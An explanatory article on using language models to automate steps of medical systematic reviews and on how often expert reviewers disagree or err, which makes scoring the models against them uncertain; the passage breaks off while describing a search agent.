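# Automating systematic reviews of medical evidence with language models, and checking them against expert reviewers

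## What a systematic review does and how its steps are scored

A systematic review is a study of other studies. Reviewers choose a question and a method in advance, gather all the research that bears on the question, judge how far to trust each study and, where possible, combine the results into a single estimate. A typical medical review examines the effect of a treatment using randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment. Guideline panels, the authorities that license drugs and the insurers that pay for them all rely on such reviews. This is one reason why Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024), in *Starting a review*, say a review should be open to audit as well as correct. Their text is the opening chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, the international network of researchers that pioneered the method.

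A systematic review is designed mainly to guard against bias. An expert who sums up a field from memory will lean on familiar papers, and trials with striking results are easier to find than trials without them. Systematic reviews take a great deal of work, so researchers now give parts of it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare the output with that of expert reviewers. The standard for a good result differs between steps of the review.

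### From the question to the data

Cochrane's *Searching for studies* (2022) lists ten steps, from defining the question to updating the finished review. A small review, *Compression stockings for preventing deep vein thrombosis in airline passengers* (Clarke, Broderick and colleagues, 2021), can illustrate most of them. It examined whether tight stockings prevent blood clots in the deep veins on flights of four hours or more.

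A systematic review starts with a protocol, which sets out the question, the rules for including studies and the planned analyses. Reviewers usually frame a question about treatment by its PICO: population, intervention, comparator and outcome. Here the population is passengers on long flights, the intervention is compression stockings, the comparator is no stockings, and the outcomes include clots with and without symptoms, leg swelling, death and side effects. The team writes the protocol first because a reviewer who has already seen the results could unintentionally pick criteria or outcomes that favour one answer. This only partly prevents bias, since most of the trials already exist by then and a specialist will know some of them. For this reason, Lasserson and colleagues want the team to include methodologists as well as people who know the disease.

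An information specialist then turns the PICO into search strings and runs them in several databases. The stockings review searched MEDLINE, Embase and four others, along with trial registers. Each hit is a record, which is a database entry with a title and usually an abstract. The search is meant to be as extensive as possible, even though it then returns a lot of irrelevant material, according to *Search strategy development* (Arber, Wood and Miller, 2024). *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 publications of completed reviews from PROSPERO, an international register in which teams announce their reviews. The searches had returned between 27 and 92,020 records, and in the median review 0.93% of records became included studies.

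Reviewers screen records in two passes. They read titles and abstracts and discard records that plainly fail the eligibility criteria, then obtain the full text of the rest and decide again. Wrongly keeping a record takes up someone's time at the next pass, but wrongly discarding one is much worse because reviewers normally never see it again.

For each study that remains, reviewers then extract data by copying into a structured table who took part, what each group received and what happened to them, including means, standard deviations and counts of events. They may also have to convert a published result into a form that the analysis can use (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*). Reviewers also judge each trial's risk of bias, which is how far flaws in its design or conduct may have distorted the result. Typical flaws are a large loss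 of participants, or staff being able to foresee which group the next participant would join. Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, RoB 2, has three verdicts: low risk, some concerns and high risk.

### Pooling the results and rating their certainty

Meta-analysis is the statistical pooling of results from several studies. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe it as a two-stage process. The reviewer first expresses every trial's result in the same measure, for instance a mean difference (the average in the treated group minus the average in the comparison group), and then takes a weighted average. In the common inverse-variance method the weight of a trial is one divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone may have moved the result:

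pooled effect = Σ(Yᵢ × wᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

Yᵢ is the effect in trial i and SEᵢ its standard error. The standard error of the pooled effect is 1 / √Σwᵢ, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, reaches 1.96 of these standard errors to either side. Suppose that three trials of a painkiller give these differences in pain score, where a negative number means less pain:

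| Trial | Mean difference | Standard error | Weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1 | 1 | 18% |
| B | −1 | 0.5 | 4 | 73% |
| C | −3 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 8% |

The weighted differences add up to −7.33 and the weights to 5.44, so the pooled effect is −1.35, with a 95% interval of −2.19 to −0.51. A plain average would have given −2. The pooled effect is closer to trial B's result because trial B is the most precise and so has the most weight. For the same reason, an error in trial B's result would distort the pooled effect the most. If someone copied that result as +1 instead of −1, the pooled effect would become +0.12 (−0.72 to 0.96) and the painkiller would seem useless.

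This calculation is a fixed-effect analysis, which usually assumes that all three trials estimate the same effect. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to differ from trial to trial, and its interval widens when the results vary more than chance would explain. For ratios, such as risk ratios, the reviewer pools their logarithms and converts the result back to a ratio.

A pooled number can be precise and still deserve little trust, so reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. They use a scheme called GRADE, which Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) describe in detail in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, imprecision, publication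 bias (results that never reached print) and indirectness, where the participants, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.

The chapter includes a table for the stockings review. Nine trials with 2,637 participants gave a risk ratio of 0.10 for symptomless clots (95% interval 0.04 to 0.26), so stockings cut the risk to a tenth, from about 10 passengers in 1,000 to 1. The raters gave this result high certainty. For clots in the surface veins the risk ratio was 0.45, but the interval ran from 0.18 to 1.13, which includes the possibility of no effect, so the raters lowered the certainty to moderate. Swelling scores were 4.7 points lower with stockings on a ten-point scale, with a narrow interval of 4.5 to 4.9. The raters still gave this result low certainty, because nobody had validated the scale and the people who measured swelling knew who had worn stockings.

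The wording of the conclusion follows the ratings. Clarke and colleagues wrote that passengers "can expect a substantial reduction" in symptomless clots, but only that surface clots "may be reduced". They drew no conclusion about death, clots in the lung or clots with symptoms, because none of these occurred in the trials.

### Two reviewers, and often more than a year

Cochrane will not publish a review by a single person. The standard in Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study is eligible, and the team to agree beforehand how to resolve disagreements. The same practice applies to data extraction and GRADE. Experts make mistakes and disagree often enough to justify the duplication, which also limits the influence of one person's opinions. Working independently matters as much as having a second person,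 because a colleague who sees the first answer may simply approve it, leaving disagreements hidden.

All this takes time, and papers on automation like to quote a figure of 67 weeks. It comes from Borah and colleagues, and it is a mean: 67.3 weeks from registered start to publication, across 192 reviews that ranged from 6 weeks to 186. Huang and Lin (2026), in *LUMEN*, a description of an automated review system, cite it as a median. The actual median was 65.8 weeks, so the slip hardly changes the number. It matters more that the figure measures calendar time, including the wait at the journal, for reviews already complete by July 2014, and that many of the reviewers probably had other jobs to do as well. (One comparison in the paper needs caution. It gives means of 42 weeks for funded reviews and 26 for the rest, and two such groups cannot average 67.)

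Working time is shorter than calendar time. An earlier study, which Borah and colleagues cite, used the time logs of specialists at a private company and found a median of 1,110 hours per review, or about 28 forty-hour weeks. Other calendar estimates are longer. *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* cites a median of 2.4 years from a Cochrane protocol to the published review. For reviews of animal experiments, *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* gives a median of 11.5 months to submission and 16.2 months to publication, though the reviewers had expected to finish in 6.8 months. Faster screening or extraction can shorten the time to submission, but not the months a review then spends at the journal.

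### Automation before language models

Attempts to save some of this labour go back two decades. The earliest study that Tóth, Berek and colleagues found in PubMed for *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* (2024) dates from 2006. The 2006 team reduced each abstract to a "bag of words", a record of which words occur in it regardless of order, and trained a simple classifier to tell eligible abstracts from the rest. They estimated that reviewers could save 20–50% of their screening time and still find 95% of the eligible studies.

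Later tools learn during screening. In active learning, a reviewer labels a few records, and the program fits a classifier to those labels and moves the most promising of the remaining records to the top. The reviewer labels these next, and the cycle repeats. Most eligible studies turn up early, so the reviewer can stop before reading every record, but it is hard to choose when to stop because nobody knows what the unread records contain. ASReview is a well-known active learning tool, and review platforms such as Rayyan also offer machine ranking. RobotReviewer, from 2016, helped with a later step by proposing some of the risk-of-bias judgements from the text of a trial report. By 2020 an experienced team using a chain of such tools had produced a complete review in two weeks (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026, *PARIS*).

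Tóth and colleagues ran their search in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, so their count gives a fair picture of the field before language models came to dominate it. Of the 123 papers they found, 89 dealt with screening records, 13 with data extraction, 9 with risk of bias, and 2 with GRADE-like ratings of the evidence. Only 15 were reviews of other subjects that had used automation, while the other 108 studied the methods themselves.

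A survey from 2022 suggests much wider use. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) reports that 89% of the survey's 253 respondents, who produced reviews, technology assessments or guidelines, had tried an automation tool, though many had later stopped using one. The two findings could both be true, because people interested in a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it, and someone who has tried a tool once may not rely on it in a published review. The respondents' main complaint was that they did not know how well a given tool performed.

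### Language models, prompts and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. The user supplies a prompt, which contains an instruction and any material it refers to, and the model generates a reply. For screening, the prompt might contain the eligibility criteria and one abstract, and the reply would be "include" or "exclude" with a reason. The main practical difference from active learning is that nobody has to label examples first. With a different prompt, the same model can extract data or draft a risk-of-bias judgement.

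An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, over several steps to finish a task. Cruz and colleagues distinguish agents, which choose their own next step, from workflows, which follow steps fixed by a programmer. Systems for reviews often combine the two. LUMEN runs its phases in a fixed order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafts the search strategy from the PICO. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini then each rate every abstract on a five-point scale, as the two human reviewers would, and Claude settles their disagreements. Ordinary statistical software pools the results.

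### Scoring a step

Evaluators score a model against a reference standard, which is a set of human decisions that they treat as correct. In screening, each record then falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are eligible records that the model kept, and false negatives (FN) are eligible records that it rejected. True negatives (TN) are ineligible records that it rejected, and false positives (FP) are ineligible records that it kept.

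Huang and Lin supply a convenient example in a test with costs at March 2026 prices. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 4,314 records that experts had already labelled, 38 of them eligible. When they counted a rating of 3 or more out of 5 as "keep", the model found 36 of the 38, with a specificity of 0.940. That implies roughly 257 false positives, and the other measures follow:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
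|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 36 / 38 = 0.947 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 4,019 / 4,276 = 0.940 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 36 / 293 = 0.12 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) | 0.22 |

Precision is very low here, with about seven in every eight records that the model kept being ineligible. The result is still useful to a review team, because people would have 293 records to check instead of 4,314. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, gives the two equal importance, so it underrates a screening tool whose main purpose is to miss nothing. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a program that rejected every record in this set would be right 99% of the time.

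Sensitivity has weaknesses too. With 38 eligible studies, each additional miss lowers it by almost three percentage points. It doesn't reflect which studies were missed, although losing a trial like B in the pooling example would matter far more than losing C. It also depends on the cut-off. When Huang and Lin required a rating of 4 or more, sensitivity on these records fell below 0.76 for every model they tried.

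Evaluators usually grade data extraction by the share of items that match the reference table. They usually grade judgements, such as risk of bias, by agreement with experts, often using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement. For a meta-analysis, they can check whether the pooled effect has the same direction as the published one and a similar size. With all of these scores, a correct answer from the model is marked wrong if the reference standard is mistaken.

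In each of two test sets, Huang and Lin found one eligible study that Claude, Gemini, GPT and the combined system all rejected. They suggest that these studies were borderline under the eligibility criteria. A weakness shared by the three models would have produced the same result, and the combined system could hardly have corrected it because it was built from those models.

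## How often expert reviewers disagree and make mistakes

A test that compares a language model with expert reviewers is only as reliable as the reviewers' decisions. Researchers have studied such decisions for more than twenty years, mostly to learn whether a review needs two people at every step. Their results also show roughly how accurate a model would have to be to outperform human reviewers.

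### Eligible studies missed at screening

*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of abstract screening. The 280 participants, recruited on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform for volunteers, received brief training and each screened 100 abstracts from one of two published reviews. On average, 12 people read each abstract. One screener found 86.6% of the eligible studies (95% interval 80.6% to 91.2%), while two found 97.5% (95.1% to 98.8%). With two screeners, specificity fell from 79.2% to 68.7%, so reviewers would have to obtain more irrelevant full texts.

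If two people each miss 13.4% of the eligible studies and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss 1.8% of them (0.134 × 0.134). The pairs in the trial missed 2.5%, which is close to that figure, so most of the misses were probably individual lapses that a second person could catch. However, screening with one person takes about 60% less time than with two, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*.

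Reviewers differ widely in how many eligible studies they miss, and a single figure for "human sensitivity" hides most of this variation. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, gathered four evaluations covering 23 screenings by nine people with screening experience. The median share of eligible studies missed was 5%, with a range from 0% to 58%. The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three with less experience. The worst result came from someone with a master's degree in public health and over two years of practice, who missed 11 of 19 studies in one review. For seven of the screenings, researchers had also rerun the meta-analysis without the missed studies. The findings changed substantially in all three screenings by that reviewer, and little or not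 at all in the four by experienced reviewers.

Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, report an error rate of 10.76% across 25 reviews at one American centre. This is the share of decisions on abstracts that differed, in either direction, from the final list of included studies, rather than the share of studies missed. Only 5.48% of records reached that list. A record is dropped if both screeners reject it, so at most one of them can have rejected any study on the list, and wrong rejections make up at most about 2.7 of the 10.76 percentage points. The rest are decisions to keep records that the team later dropped, often a sensible choice when an abstract gives too little detail. The error rate doesn't count studies that both screeners wrongly rejected.

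### Slips and choices in data extraction

Published error rates for data extraction vary widely, partly because some researchers count wrong numbers and others count reviews with at least one wrong number. Xu and colleagues checked 201 reviews of adverse events and found that 1,762 of 10,386 extracted items (17%) were wrong, according to *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026). Gøtzsche and colleagues rechecked two trials in each of 27 meta-analyses that used standardised mean differences, which express effects in standard deviations so that reviewers can pool results from different scales. In 63% of the meta-analyses, the effect for at least one of the two trials was off by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

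That second check is one of six studies in Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*. In one of the six, beginners and experienced extractors both had a median error rate of about 25%, though the beginners were slower. In another, having one person extract the data and a second check them produced about 22% more errors, in relative terms, than having two people extract independently, but it took 49 minutes less on average and the pooled effects hardly differed. Tahmasebi and colleagues put the usual error rate at around 15% and link to this review, but it gives no such average. The closest figure in the review is one study's rate of inaccurate values, 13.6% to 15.7%, which excludes omissions.

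Some of these "errors" are choices the reviewers made. Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013), in *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, compared three reviews of the same hip replacement trials: their own, one from Cochrane and one from the *BMJ*. They went back to the trial reports and classified each difference from their own numbers as an error or a choice. One trial report gave a total of seven deaths but no breakdown by group, and the *BMJ* team entered three and four. For another trial, the same team swapped the sizes of the two groups. Anyone can confirm that both are errors by checking the trial reports.

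The number of patients who needed a revision (a repeat operation) is harder to determine. The three teams each extracted a different result from one trial with 60 patients in each group. Carroll and colleagues counted only operations to revise the implant and got 0 in both groups. The Cochrane team included a "wound revision" and got 1 and 0. The *BMJ* team included operations on the other hip and for leg injuries, and got 4 and 3. The last choice looks the weakest, but each result follows from a definition of "revision", and the two other teams had not explained theirs.

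Errors affected 8% to 17% of the numbers, and choices affected 8% to 42%, depending on the outcome and the review. Mathes and colleagues, summarising this work, count both as errors and so report a rate of up to 42%. The percentages are rough because each outcome involved only 16 to 24 numbers. Carroll and colleagues describe the effect on the pooled results as small. For revisions, however, the risk ratio was 0.33 (0.17 to 0.64) with their own data and 0.47 (0.22 to 1.01) with the *BMJ* data, and only the second interval is compatible with no difference.

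Hamilton and colleagues tested whole reviews. Two experienced reviewers repeated the full-text screening, extraction and pooling of ten published reviews without seeing the original results. They disagreed with the original teams on 13 of 185 articles. Only three of these disagreements came from mistakes by the replicators. Eight arose because the eligibility criteria were ambiguous in the published review or because the study coordinator had passed them on incorrectly, and two remained unexplained. In extraction there were 27 discrepancies over 40 reports:

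| Cause of the discrepancy | Number |
|---|---|
| Trivial differences between statistical programs | 9 |
| Reading values off a graph | 7 |
| Review unclear about which result to extract | 7 |
| Error by the original reviewers | 3 |
| Unknown | 1 |

At first, eight of the ten replicated meta-analyses differed from the original by more than 10% in the pooled effect or the width of its interval. Five still did after the replicators corrected their own mistakes and obtained the missing details, but none differed in the direction or statistical significance of the effect. When two information specialists reran the searches, about half returned a number of records that differed from the published number by more than 10%.

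These reviews were probably better than most, because Hamilton and colleagues required full reporting and only 10 of 300 candidates qualified. They cite a study by Ford and colleagues, who got less reassuring results when they checked eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Six of the eight had missed 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35, and the eight reviews contained 80 extraction errors. Correcting these mistakes changed whether the result was statistically significant in 4 of 16 meta-analyses.

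### Two corrections for chance

For judgements such as risk of bias there is often no right answer to look up, so researchers measure whether raters agree. Simple percentages flatter raters who give almost everything the same verdict. Cohen's κ and Gwet's AC1 both correct for this with the same general formula:

coefficient = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The two coefficients differ only in how they estimate pₑ:

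κ: pₑ = Σ aₖbₖ

AC1: pₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (q − 1)

In these formulas, aₖ and bₖ are the shares of items that raters A and B put in category k, πₖ is the average of the two, and q is the number of categories. Suppose two raters each call 5 of 100 trials high risk, but never the same ones. They agree on the 90 trials that neither flagged.

| | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
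| Agreement expected by chance | 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 | 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 |
| Coefficient | −0.05 | 0.89 |

κ treats the raters as if they handed out verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Two people who say "not high" 95% of the time would then agree on 90.5% of trials anyway, so their actual 90% earns no credit. In Gwet's formula, chance agreement is greatest when raters use the categories equally and shrinks when one category dominates. If each rater had called 50 trials high risk and they had still agreed on 90, pₑ would be 0.5 under both formulas and both coefficients would be 0.80.

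The raters agree about most trials, as the AC1 suggests, but they can't be relied on to identify high-risk trials, as κ suggests, because they never flagged the same one. Readers therefore need the table of counts as well as the coefficient. For ordered verdicts, such as those of RoB 2, researchers often use a weighted κ or AC2, the weighted form of AC1. Both give partial credit when two raters are only one category apart. By a common convention, values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate and up to 0.80 as substantial.

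### Agreement on risk of bias, GRADE and AMSTAR 2

Agreement on RoB 2 can be very low, even among experienced reviewers. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Minozzi and colleagues that found a κ of 0.16 for the overall rating and 0.04 for the domain on deviations from the intended treatment. In that domain, raters must decide whether the review is about the effect of being assigned to a treatment or of sticking to it, and then judge whether departures from the plan mattered. A later study by Minozzi's group found better reliability when reviewers had written instructions for applying the tool.

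Training together also seems to help. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), three experienced reviewers had a week of joint training. For trials where the question was the effect of assignment, their agreement (κ) was 0.57 on the overall rating but still only 0.27 on deviations from the intended treatment.

Reviewers also disagreed when using the older tool, RoB 1. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared ratings of physiotherapy trials by Cochrane reviewers and by outsiders who had not seen those ratings. Overall κ was 0.02. In 45 trials the Cochrane reviewers chose "high" where the outsiders chose "unclear", which may be more because they handled missing information differently than because they read the trials differently. Agreement also depends on the item.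 *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* includes trials that more than one review had rated. The ratings matched in 90% of cases for allocation concealment (whether staff could foresee the next assignment), with a κ of 0.82, but κ was −0.04 for the blinding of participants and staff.

GRADE ratings of certainty require further judgements. In *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), two experienced people independently rated the evidence in each of three reviews. For the overall rating, κ was 0.44 in the first review and 0.18 in the third. In the second, κ could not be calculated because one rater gave everything the same verdict, but the two agreed 58% of the time. Agreement on precision was low in every review, with κ near 0.2. The raters found it hard to say how much data would be enough and how large an effect would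 matter clinically, especially when there was no meta-analysis. Some raters also used the lowest category only for questions with no evidence, while others used it for weak evidence.

Other researchers are more positive. *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013) concludes that two trained raters can assess evidence reliably. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* describes agreement in the literature as fair to substantial. It also cites work in which imprecision was one of the most consistent reasons for lowering a rating, which is the opposite of Hartling's experience. The two sets of raters assessed different evidence, which may explain part of the difference.

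AMSTAR 2 is a 16-item checklist for judging a finished review. In Perry, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), *A comparison of two assessment tools used in overviews of systematic reviews*, three people applied it to 31 reviews of complementary therapies. Median agreement, measured with AC1 or AC2, was 0.61. Agreement was lowest (0.19) on whether the reviewers had satisfactorily explained differences between study results, and highest (0.97) on whether they had listed the studies they excluded and justified the exclusions. Raters can simply look for that list and its justifications, but the ratings were also lopsided, as only 3 of the 31 reviews received a final "yes" on this item. With the first version of AMSTAR, *Inter-rater reliability of AMSTAR is dependent on the pair of reviewers* found κ values between 0.41 and 0.69, depending on the pair.

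### Fifty trials, three sets of ratings

Gandhi and colleagues compared disagreement between human reviewers with a model's performance. They randomly selected 50 meta-analyses that were published between 2020 and 2025 and had RoB 2 ratings, then randomly selected one trial from each. These trials already had ratings from the original reviews. Three members of Gandhi's team rated them again independently, without seeing the earlier ratings, and settled their differences by discussion or through a fourth person. In April and May 2025, the team also had ChatGPT-o3, an OpenAI model, rate the trials. They opened a new chat for each trial, uploaded the full article and supplied a prompt based on the RoB 2 guidance.

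| Comparison, overall rating | Exact agreement | Weighted κ (95% interval) | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the panel with one another | 70% | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Original authors and panel | 54% | 0.36 (0.15 to 0.55) | 0.46 |
| ChatGPT-o3 and panel | 46% | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.33 |
| ChatGPT-o3 and original authors | 36% | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.30) | 0.15 |

The original authors agreed with the panel on 54% of the 50 trials and the model on 46%, a difference of only four trials, and the intervals for κ overlap widely. The original authors were closer to the panel on randomisation (κ 0.63 against 0.43 for the model), while the model was closer on missing data, measurement of the outcome and selective reporting. On deviations from the intended treatment, κ between the model and the panel was 0.03, although AC2 was at least 0.56 for every pair in every domain. The two measures can differ this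 much when most ratings fall in one category, and the panel had rated 40 of the 50 trials low risk on deviations.

They differed more clearly in how severely they judged trials. The original authors rated 12% of trials high risk, the panel 22% and the model 34%. With the panel as the reference standard, the original authors and the model had the same sensitivity, each finding 5 of the panel's 11 high-risk trials. But the original authors rated only one other trial high risk, while the model rated 12 others high risk. All three agreed on a high-risk rating for only three trials. The model rated seven trials "high" that the original authors had rated "low", and the reverse never happened.

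The model was not necessarily too strict. On a scale from 0 for low risk of bias to 2 for high, the original review authors' ratings averaged 0.36 below the panel's, while the model's averaged 0.18 above the panel's, a difference that chance could explain. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that review authors have an incentive to be lenient, since a low risk of bias makes their conclusions look firmer. Review authors may also know more about a trial than its published article contains.

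The prompt probably also mattered. Gandhi and colleagues instructed the model to judge only what the article reported, whereas the panel looked up trial registries. The model could browse the web, but they think this instruction discouraged it from doing so and led it to penalise incomplete reporting. Their explanation is plausible for selective reporting, because a registry entry lists the planned outcomes, but less convincing for randomisation, where the model rated 18% of trials high risk and the panel rated 6%. Newer models have since replaced o3, and Gandhi's team tried only one prompt, so the model's scores are a poor guide to what a current system can do, but the figures for the human raters are not outdated in the same way.

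The published ratings also appear to contain a mistake. A 2012 trial by Davis is rated high risk in one domain but low risk overall, which the RoB 2 rules don't allow. The panel rated the trial high risk. If the original authors meant to do the same, their agreement with the panel rises to 56%, and the number of direct contradictions between them falls from three to two.

### How an unreliable reference standard changes a model's score

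Two experts who each answer a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of items. If one expert's answers serve as the reference standard, a model as good as the experts will score 82%, a model that is right 95% of the time will score 86%, and a perfect model will score 90%. Errors in the reference therefore lower the scores of good models and shrink the differences between them, which makes a real improvement harder to detect.

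The assumption that models and experts make unrelated mistakes matters because a model that shares the experts' misconceptions can outscore a better one. Evaluators will count its errors as correct answers. In screening, for example, if both human reviewers missed an eligible study, evaluators will record a false positive for a model that finds it and a true negative for a model that also misses it.

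Huang and colleagues show how much measured accuracy can depend on the reference ratings. They scored the same RoB 2 judgements by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collected up to August 2024, against the ratings in Cochrane reviews and against those of their own panel. Accuracy on selective reporting was 73.8% against the Cochrane ratings and 93.8% against the panel's. Average accuracy across the domains was 65.2% against Cochrane and 74.2% against the panel.

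The two human groups disagreed partly about how much to assume. One Cochrane team accepted that a trial had concealed its allocation, although the report did not mention it, because experienced investigators had run the trial. Huang's panel did not make such assumptions. Its members ignored appendices and protocols so that they worked from the same text as the model, and the team had refined the prompt on six other trials until the model's answers fitted the panel's ratings. The higher score partly reflects these steps, so a review team with different habits should not expect the same result.

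### Remedies and their weaknesses

The usual remedy is adjudication, in which the raters discuss each disagreement or a third person decides. This catches many slips, but not mistakes that both raters made, because only disagreements are reviewed. On matters of judgement, the result may depend more on the adjudicator than on the evidence. In the 2013 GRADE study, rating by consensus did not improve reliability. Adjudication also makes contested items look as certain as the rest. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, a 2025 test of the AI review platform ISLaR, human reviewers disagreed on 22 of 160 abstracts and another researcher decided. The platform made 6 of its 29 errors on those 22 abstracts, an error rate of 27%, compared with 17% on the others. A different adjudicator might have agreed with the platform on the contested abstracts.

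Adjudicators who can see the model's answer may be swayed by it. Hamilton's replicators changed 10 of their 13 disputed screening decisions after seeing the original reviewers' results. They often had good reason, because they had also received criteria they previously lacked, but it is hard to tell afterwards whether a reviewer corrected a mistake or was swayed by the other answer.

Evaluators can also use more independent raters, so that individual mistakes tend to cancel out and the spread of answers shows which items are contested. This takes considerable time, since Huang's reviewers needed an average of 31.5 minutes to assess one trial. Extra raters also don't remove errors that all of them share, and people from one team may agree because they have adopted the same conventions. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, pairs within the review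 team reached an average κ of 0.92 on AMSTAR 2 and 0.75 on GRADE, far above most of the figures for separate groups. Members of Gandhi's panel agreed with each other on 70% of trials and with the original authors on 54%.

Another approach is to test whether the model disagrees with experts more than they disagree with each other. This is fairer than expecting perfect agreement, but when experts barely agree, as with a κ of 0.16, a model could match them and still be of little use. The model and the experts also need to judge the same items with the same information, and detecting a modest gap takes far more than 50 trials. Similar levels of agreement can also hide errors in opposite directions, such as when one rater is lenient and another is severe.

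It helps to sort the disagreements by cause before counting them, as Carroll and Hamilton did with extracted data. If a reviewer made a slip, evaluators can correct the reference standard and rescore the model. If two readings are defensible, evaluators can accept either, or set a rule in advance and give it to both the reviewers and the model. Sorting takes time, and whoever does it must not know which answer came from the model. It works better for a count of deaths than for a GRADE rating, because experts may not agree on whether a differing GRADE rating is an error.

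## Searching for studies and screening them

Reviewers, human or model, can judge only the records that a search returns, so a study that the search misses is rarely found later. Language models can draft the search query, search on their own as agents, and screen the results.

### Building a Boolean query

A Boolean query joins search terms with the operators OR and AND. The searcher lists the different ways in which authors might express a concept, joins them with OR, and then joins the concepts with AND. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, searched PubMed, a free database of medical literature, for studies of shoulder surgery in patients whose bones were still growing. In shortened form, their query was:

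(adolescent OR pediatric OR skeletally immature) AND (shoulder instability OR latarjet OR bankart)

The last two terms are names of operations. A record has to match at least one term in each bracket. The full query returned 2,747 records.

Adding a concept to a query with AND can only remove records, so it is riskier than adding a term with OR, which can only add them. For a second review, on infections after ankle replacement, the same team required a term for infection or wound complications. That query could miss a study that reports infections in a table but not in its title or abstract.

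Most medical databases also label records with subject headings, a fixed vocabulary that gives papers on one topic the same label whatever words their authors chose. A thorough query combines these headings with free-text terms. Wills (2026), in *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools*, describes how a search specialist builds one. Wills reads around the topic to collect terms, looks for published searches to adapt, and tests whether keywords bring in relevant records or mostly irrelevant ones. Another specialist checks the query with PRESS, a validated tool. Wills then translates it for each database, because the headings and syntax differ.

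Such checks are worthwhile because mistakes are easy to make. Vivekanantha's published query for a third review, on elbow fractures, lists "pediatric" twice and has an extra closing bracket. One "pediatric" may originally have been the British spelling, "paediatric", and both mistakes may have been introduced during printing, but anyone who copies the query will copy them too.

### Queries drafted by a model

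A model can draft a query from a single instruction, but the result is easier to check if the model works in steps. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (Nasser, 2026) has a model break down the review's objective, extract the PICO, turn it into concepts, list synonyms for each concept and only then write the Boolean query. A reviewer can inspect every intermediate result and, for example, add a missing synonym before the search misses any records.

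The queries reached an average sensitivity of 0.9 on part of a public dataset. In a review with 40 eligible studies, a query with that sensitivity would miss four before screening began. The number of records returned also matters, because a search for just "shoulder" would find nearly every study of shoulder surgery but return more records than the team could screen.

Practitioners are cautious about such queries. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, the librarian Tay sees mostly little benefit in having a language model write Boolean strings for a database, though Tay has since qualified this view. Wills sees some use for AI in suggesting extra terms and as a second check for errors. When models translate searches between databases, they sometimes invent subject headings, and Wills expects that checking the output would take as long as translating by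 hand. This is one specialist's estimate, and nobody timed the work.

### Agents that search by themselves

An agent can revise its query after seeing what the first attempt returned. Clarke and Smucker (2026), in *Boolean queries are all you need?*, built a simple agent around GPT-5.5. The model writes a query, receives a 200-word excerpt from the best match, and grades it for relevance from 0 to 3. It then writes a new query, views the next result of an earlier one, or opens a full document. The loop ends after 50 graded documents or 100 calls to the model. For a question about which social issues goth rock addressed, one query combined the genre's name with general words such as "society" and "political". Another used "alienation" and "despair", and a third replaced the exact phrase with "goth" and "post-punk".

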